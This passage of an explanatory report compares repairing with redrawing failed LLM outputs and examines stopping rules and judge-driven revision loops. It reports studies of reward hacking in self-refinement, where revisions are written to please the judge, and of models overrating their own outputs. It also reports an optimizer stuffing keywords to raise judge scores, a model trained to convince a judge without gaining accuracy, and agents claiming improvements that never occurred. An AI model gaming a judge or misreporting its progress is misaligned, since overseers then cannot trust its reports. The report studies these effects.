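Here too, showing a model its own failed attempt caused the drop. Showing it a failed proof of another theorem did not, so the longer prompt can't explain the result. Qwen copied its own failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%.

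Seeing the error message helped Qwen repair failed proofs, but repair with the message still did not beat drawing a new proof. Most of the gain from the message came from 50 problems whose failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. On those, adding the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25, compared with a rise from 10 to 15 on the other 117.

The researchers also let each model make up to 64 attempts on 11 problems. With Qwen, redrawing solved 62.8% and repair with error messages solved 44.5%, but with so few problems the difference could be chance. The gap was clear with DeepSeek-Prover, where redrawing solved 75.3% and repair solved 24.5%.

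Comparing repair with redrawing by number of attempts favors repair, because each repair prompt includes a history of earlier failures and so uses more tokens. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a redraw. When each series of attempts was limited to 200,000 total tokens, repair trailed redrawing by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover, although one of two statistical tests left the Qwen result uncertain. When only output tokens were counted, the two methods were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, but repair still trailed by 28 points for DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000.

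The evidence is less one-sided for a single retry. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) compared one redraw with one repair on 72 tasks in Python, SQL and shell scripting. Both methods started from the same first answer and ran only if that answer failed a small set of public tests. Rykhtik graded the final answers with a larger set of hidden tests.

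| Tasks solved out of 72 | Ornith 1.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 37 | 40 |
| One redraw after rejection | 43 | 45 |
| One repair after rejection | 38 | 46 |
| Perfect retry after every rejection | 55 | 63 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Counting the tokens in the first answer, repair used about 14% more tokens than redrawing for Ornith and 21% more for Gemma. Neither method could correct the wrong first answers that the public tests had accepted, 17 from Ornith and 9 from Gemma (last row), because accepted answers were not retried.

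Arimbur (2026) reports better results from repair in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, had up to four rounds to fix their own failed programs, using the error messages. Success rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of programming tasks and by 16 to 30 on another, with 76% to 95% of the gains coming in the first two rounds. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong result.

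Arimbur also compared repair with redrawing for four of the models and concluded that repair becomes more advantageous as models improve. But as Rykhtik points out, the redraws used random sampling and the repairs did not, so the comparison changed two things at once.

On short, checkable tasks, redrawing is the better default for small and medium-sized models. The case for it is weaker for stronger models and longer tasks. Li and Li cite a theorem-proving agent, built on frontier models with library search and a managed context, for which refinement took fewer samples and cost less than repeated fresh attempts. Redrawing a forty-page report to correct one date would also be wasteful, though none of these experiments tested small corrections to long documents.

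The shop can test whether repairs or redraws work better for its own messages. It can take one rejected draft from each pilot prompt that has one, generate a redraw and a repair for each, and have staff label the replies without knowing which is which. If a repair takes twice as many tokens as a redraw, the fair comparison is between the repair and whichever of two redraws the judge picks.

### Deciding when to stop repairing

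The limits for independent draws do not carry over directly, because each repair starts from the previous answer and may damage it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a rule called VRR-Stop that tracks the probability q that the current answer is right. After the judge votes m times and accepts k times, the updated probability is

q(updated) = q·t^k·(1 − t)^(m − k) / [q·t^k·(1 − t)^(m − k) + (1 − q)·f^k·(1 − f)^(m − k)]

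One more repair is expected to add (1 − q)·α − q·β. The system stops when this is zero or less, which happens once q reaches α/(α + β).

Suppose 60% of the assistant's drafts are right and the judge votes three times on each, with t, f, α and β as before. If the judge accepts the draft in two votes, q rises to 79%, which is above 75%, so the system sends it. If the judge accepts it in only one, q falls to 10% and the system repairs it. For the repaired draft, q starts at 36%. Two acceptances now raise q only to 58%, so the system repairs the draft again, even though the same votes would have been enough for a first draft.

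The team estimates t and f from repeated votes without labels, and α and β from up to 300 labeled pairs of answers before and after repair. Those pairs come from runs that revised every answer, so the judge's verdicts do not skew the sample. The update assumes that repeated votes are independent, so q will move too far if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

Wu and colleagues also tested a fallback called VRR-Guard, which keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new version gets at least δ more acceptances. The experiments used eight votes and δ = 5. The table shows results on grade-school math, with Qwen2.5-3B as generator, repairer and judge.

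| Method | Normal repair prompt | Corrupted repair prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Five rounds for every answer | 0.875 | 0.116 |
| VRR-Stop | 0.845 | 0.722 |
| VRR-Guard | 0.810 | 0.742 |

The researchers caused the collapse to 0.116 artificially, by changing numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of each problem while the judge saw the original. In one example, they changed "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", and the repairer changed a correct answer of $75 to $40. The judge voted eight times on each answer, accepting the correct one four times and the wrong one six times. A shop could cause a milder version of this fault by leaving the purchase date out of its repair prompt, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary repair fails this badly.

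Five fixed rounds is also a weak baseline, since it revises even answers that the judge has accepted. Stopping when most votes accepted the answer scored 0.690 with the corrupted prompt. VRR-Stop beat that rule by 3.2 points, a statistically clear difference. It also beat no repair by 2.2 points, but that difference was not statistically clear (interval −0.4 to +4.8 points). With the normal prompt, five fixed rounds did best, because repair broke only 2% of right answers.

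Both runs show that α and β can change from round to round. With the normal prompt, the chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were already fixed. With the corrupted prompt, the balance point calculated from the first-round rates was 0.29, but accuracy fell well below that. A team that allows several rounds should therefore measure the rates for each round separately.

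VRR-Stop fails when the judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In another corrupted-prompt test, the judge, Llama-3-8B, accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. The unlabeled estimate put its false rejection rate at 8% when it was actually 61%. VRR-Stop therefore gave rejections far too much weight and kept repairing right answers, and accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.223. VRR-Guard ended at 0.793, mainly because it rarely replaced the first answer. Labeling a sample of answers would have exposed the problem with the judge before deployment.

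### Why keeping the best attempt can still lose quality

*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. It makes up to three attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Retries seem harmless under this rule, since the system can always fall back on the first answer, and the paper claims that they never produce worse answers.

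The claim is true of the judge's score, because the highest of three scores can't be lower than the first, but it isn't true of quality. If the support assistant's first reply is A, which is correct and scores 7, and a retry produces B, the false promise that scores 9, the system replaces A with B.

The fix-and-break model shows when such losses outweigh the gains. Suppose the system revises every answer once and keeps the version with the higher score. When one version is right and the other wrong, the judge scores the right one higher with probability r, and there are no ties. The change in the share of right answers is

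(1 − q)·α·r − q·β·(1 − r)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a system that starts at 0.85 gains only if r is above 65%, while one that starts at 0.60 gains if r is above 33%. The better the first answers are, the more accurate the judge has to be for the system to benefit from keeping the best attempt.

Xiong and colleagues' results do not establish the guarantee. Accuracy rose from 53% with one attempt to 86% with retries, but the judge in that test had access to the correct answers. Without those answers, as in deployment, the figure was 31%, which Xiong and colleagues call an acceptance rate in one place and accuracy in another. In that setting, the judge sent 33 of 150 questions back for a retry, and they count 12 as corrected and 21 as still wrong. They include no category for right answers that a retry made wrong, even though they suggest that an overly strict check on numbers triggered needless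 retries, which may have introduced new errors.

Wu and colleagues' test with the Llama judge is a counterexample. Keeping the attempt with the most acceptances, without requiring a margin, scored about 0.34, compared with 0.803 for the unrepaired answers. Most of the later versions were wrong, and the judge was nearly as likely to favor them as the original.

Requiring a margin makes bad replacements much rarer. With t = 0.9, f = 0.2, eight independent votes and δ = 5, the system would almost never replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it would adopt only about 79% of real fixes and need eight judge calls for every version. Repair can still lower accuracy even with a margin. With Mistral-7B as the judge, VRR-Guard did 2 points worse than no repair, a small but statistically clear loss.

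Retries can't lose a correct answer if the judge never rejects one and the system stops at the first acceptance. In Rykhtik's experiment, the public tests rejected no correct first answer, but a false rejection on a later attempt could still have lost a correct answer. Model judges do reject correct answers, and revisions that respond to a judge's comments may raise the score without improving the answer. A team that keeps the best attempt should therefore also save the first answer and have staff compare the two on a sample of the cases where they differ.

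## When revisions are written to please the judge

Comparing the first answer with the last matters most when the generator is given the judge's comments. In best-of-n, the judge's preferences determine only which draft is selected, and the generator would have written all of the drafts anyway. In a repair loop, the generator revises its last draft using a description of what the judge scores higher, so the whole range of likely answers can shift further toward the judge's preferences with each round.

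### An answer that keeps growing

Suppose the support assistant starts with headset reply C, which states the returns policy correctly and explains the exception for faulty items. The judge tends to give more detailed replies higher scores.

| Version | The judge asks for | The assistant adds | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | – | – | 90 | 8 |
| Round 1 | More about the process | How to pack and post a headset | 140 | 9 |
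| Round 2 | More background | Why the shop limits returns to 30 days | 185 | 9 |
| Round 3 | Exact timing | A refund within five working days, which the policy does not mention | 230 | 10 |

The first draft already answered the question. Rounds 1 and 2 make the reply longer but no more correct, and round 3 adds a promise the shop may not keep.

Independent drafts would rarely get this long. If drafts average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40, only about one in 340 reaches 230 words. Even if the judge always picked the longest of sixteen drafts, its pick would average about 191 words. But the judge's comments can also improve a reply. If the judge had pointed out the missing exception in the curt reply A, the same loop would have produced reply C.

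### The essay study

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge's scores with human scores over five rounds of revision. They started with 23 human-written college application essays and used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both judge and author. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and suggested changes. Three people rated each version with the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

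GPT-3.5 scored the original essays about as people did, but it scored its own revisions much higher. In the last round its scores stayed high while the human scores fell. Both kept rising only for grammar. A separate copy of GPT-3.5, which read one essay at a time without giving feedback, stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from judging inside the revision loop.

In one published example, the judge's feedback was to deepen the reflection. The author reworded the opening and added two general sentences about leadership after the essay's closing joke, and the depth score went from 7 to 9.

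The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. Judge and human scores diverged when both roles saw the same history, and more so with three shared rounds than with one. When the roles saw different amounts of history, the gap was not statistically significant, though 23 essays are too few to rule out a gap. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the human scores for its essays rose in later rounds. Both models are old, so the study shows that the effect can happen but doesn't measure how large it is today.

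### Models scoring their own translations

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured *self-bias*, the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the true score. They tested six models on translating four less common languages into English, writing texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and mathematics. In each round, the model criticized its output, revised it, and kept the revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous version.

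Translation scores run from 0 (perfect) to −25, with 5 points off for each major error. The table shows self-bias on Yoruba, with a graduate student's ratings of 50 examples as the true scores.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

By the end, GPT-4 was overrating its translations by the equivalent of nearly three major errors each. The translations had become more fluent but not more accurate. On the concept task, the texts did improve, but the models' own estimates of their quality rose faster.

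The acceptance rule explains part of this growth, because it lets the model's own score rise but never fall. Like the winner's curse, this effect doesn't require comments. When Llama-2-7B chose the best of several independent translations instead of revising one, its self-bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

The judge's preference for predictable text, mentioned earlier, may add to the effect, because each revision puts more of the answer into the model's own words. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found this preference in most of the models they tested in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

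Self-bias was much lower when Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-criticism with feedback from a program that could see a reference translation. The program reported the place, type and severity of each error but not the correction. Translation quality rose over five rounds on an automatic measure. In one example, GPT-4 had mistranslated a sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. After two revisions with its own feedback, GPT-4 scored the sentence as perfect even though it still mentioned rats. Two revisions with the outside feedback fixed the error. A deployed system has no reference translation, but a shop's judge can check against the shop's written returns policy.

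### What newer studies add

The essay study was convincing because people scored every round, but no study of current models seems to have done the same. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents and revised them over four rounds, with either a judge's report or only a request to improve the draft.

| Reasoning setting | First draft | Revised without the report | Revised with the report |
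|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-high | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Reading the report raised the judge's own scores by about 0.4 points out of 10. A patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts an average of 1.85 points lower than the judge did. Their overall scores correlated at 0.72, but their scores for the strength of the legal claims correlated at only 0.10. The study gives no attorney scores by round, so the 0.4-point gain could reflect better drafting or better guessing of what the judge likes.

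The nearest recent counterpart to the essay result is a pilot study by Park and Choi (2026), *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, with three runs per set-up. In each run, a current agent edited a signup page over six cycles, while a customer simulator that the agent could not access counted signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles across the set-ups, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, signups rose from 33 to a peak of 95 and then fell to 77.

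*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a plainer case of writing for the judge. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so an automatic prompt optimizer made every explanation open with a stock preamble full of them, which raised the score without adding meaning.

Repeated revision can also lower quality without shifting outputs toward what the judge scores highly. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into HTML and revise the result seven times. On 476 financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On a second set of 272 tables, it hardly changed. When Kim removed the judge's comments and asked only for improvement, the average loss on 99 of the financial tables was the same, so repeated requests to rewrite were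 enough to damage tables that had been right.

Evidence from coding is mixed on whether repeated revision makes work worse. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), an agent had four rounds on each of 55 real bug reports. At most 2.9% of rounds made the work worse, and most later rounds changed nothing. That loop stopped once a task passed. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced a small Qwen model to keep revising short programs. With up-to-date test results in the prompt, the share of correct programs fell from 82% after one revision to 67% after two. The difference between the models may explain the different results as much as the stopping rule does.

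### A second judge and separate contexts

In the essay study, a second judge that never gave feedback worked as a monitor, and its scores stayed near the human ones. Using separate judges to select versions worked less well in Kim's tests, where judges from other model families that had taken no part in the loop scored stored versions of 75 to 143 tables. On average, the versions they ranked highest were worse than the first output and no better than random picks.

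A second judge can also share the first judge's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model against a judge until the judge passed 94% of its math answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The paper reports that the effect extended to other judges. Training against a judge is a stronger pressure than a few rounds of comments, but the second judge still needs its own audit on final versions from the loop. If a team then adjusts the loop to raise the second judge's scores, it needs a third judge.

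The check also needs fresh prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the reported gains from tuning an instruction against 16 test items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0 points.

The evidence partly supports giving the writer and the judge separate contexts. Different histories worked better in the essay study, but only with GPT-3.5. In the translation study, the models saw only the latest version and feedback, and their bias still grew, so hiding the history is not enough.

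Earlier scores should stay out of the judge's prompt in any case. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Labeling a text as a revision with a randomly chosen low earlier score lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Their acceptance rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. A warning to disregard the label did not reduce the effect on scores in the one case tested, and neither did step-by-step reasoning. A judge given the loop's history can therefore be too harsh as well as too generous.

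### Limiting feedback to named errors

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this safeguard in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Models revised answers to instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length or keywords. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could see the instructions. The table shows how the share of requirements met changed after one round on 300 answers.

| Feedback to the generator | Change, in points |
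|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +5.9 |
| The judge's score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 |
| The judge's comments in free text | +5.9 |
| The judge's list of failed requirements | +1.3 |
| The program's list of failed requirements | +7.4 |

Pointing out specific errors helped most when the list of errors was correct and least when the judge wrote it. When the judge gave its feedback as a list, it wrongly flagged 61% of the requirements that answers already met, compared with 52% when it wrote free text. The list format doesn't make a judge accurate, so a team should measure how many of its judge's complaints are true before passing them on. The result also depends on the judge. With free-text comments from Claude Haiku 4.5, the gain was 7.1 points.

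The information given to the judge matters more. When it saw only the answer, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round and to 68% after three. In another test, the judge also saw the user's request but not the requirements, as would happen if they were in a system prompt it wasn't shown. One round still lowered the share by 8 points. A judge that checks customer support replies without the returns policy in its prompt is in the same position.

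Each complaint also has to describe the current version. Gao and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model 135 chances to revise programs that were already correct. It broke 4 when it saw current test results and 34 when it saw results from an earlier, faulty version. A loop that passes along every old comment makes the same mistake more likely.

### Capping growth and checking against the first version

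The mechanism is a reason to cap answer length, but no one seems to have tested a cap in a feedback loop. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) found that repeated refinement made answers wordier even without a judge, and that the ninth revision beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

The closest tested safeguard is Kim's instruction to keep the existing table structure unless the image clearly required a change. Without judge feedback, the instruction cut the share of financial tables with severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8%, though it didn't raise average quality. Exploratory results suggest that this protection may not hold once the judge's comments are restored.

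A cap on percentage growth would be a poor choice for the shop, because the useful revision from reply A to reply C more than doubles the length. A fixed ceiling, such as 100 words, would allow that revision and block all three rounds in the example. But it wouldn't stop the assistant from replacing useful words with warmer ones.

Comparing the revised version blind with the first version shows whether the loop helps, regardless of what the judge favors. The essay study used blind human ratings this way, and Kim compared outputs with known correct tables and found that the first output was the safest choice. Neither study tested a deployed system that went back to its first answers after failing such a check.

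The shop can run the comparison on 100 pilot prompts, with staff checking both replies against the returns policy before choosing the better one. The margin of error is about 10 points, so a 55% win rate would not show that the final version is better. Staff could also compare a third reply, revised without the judge's comments, to see whether the comments help or a second pass alone does as well.
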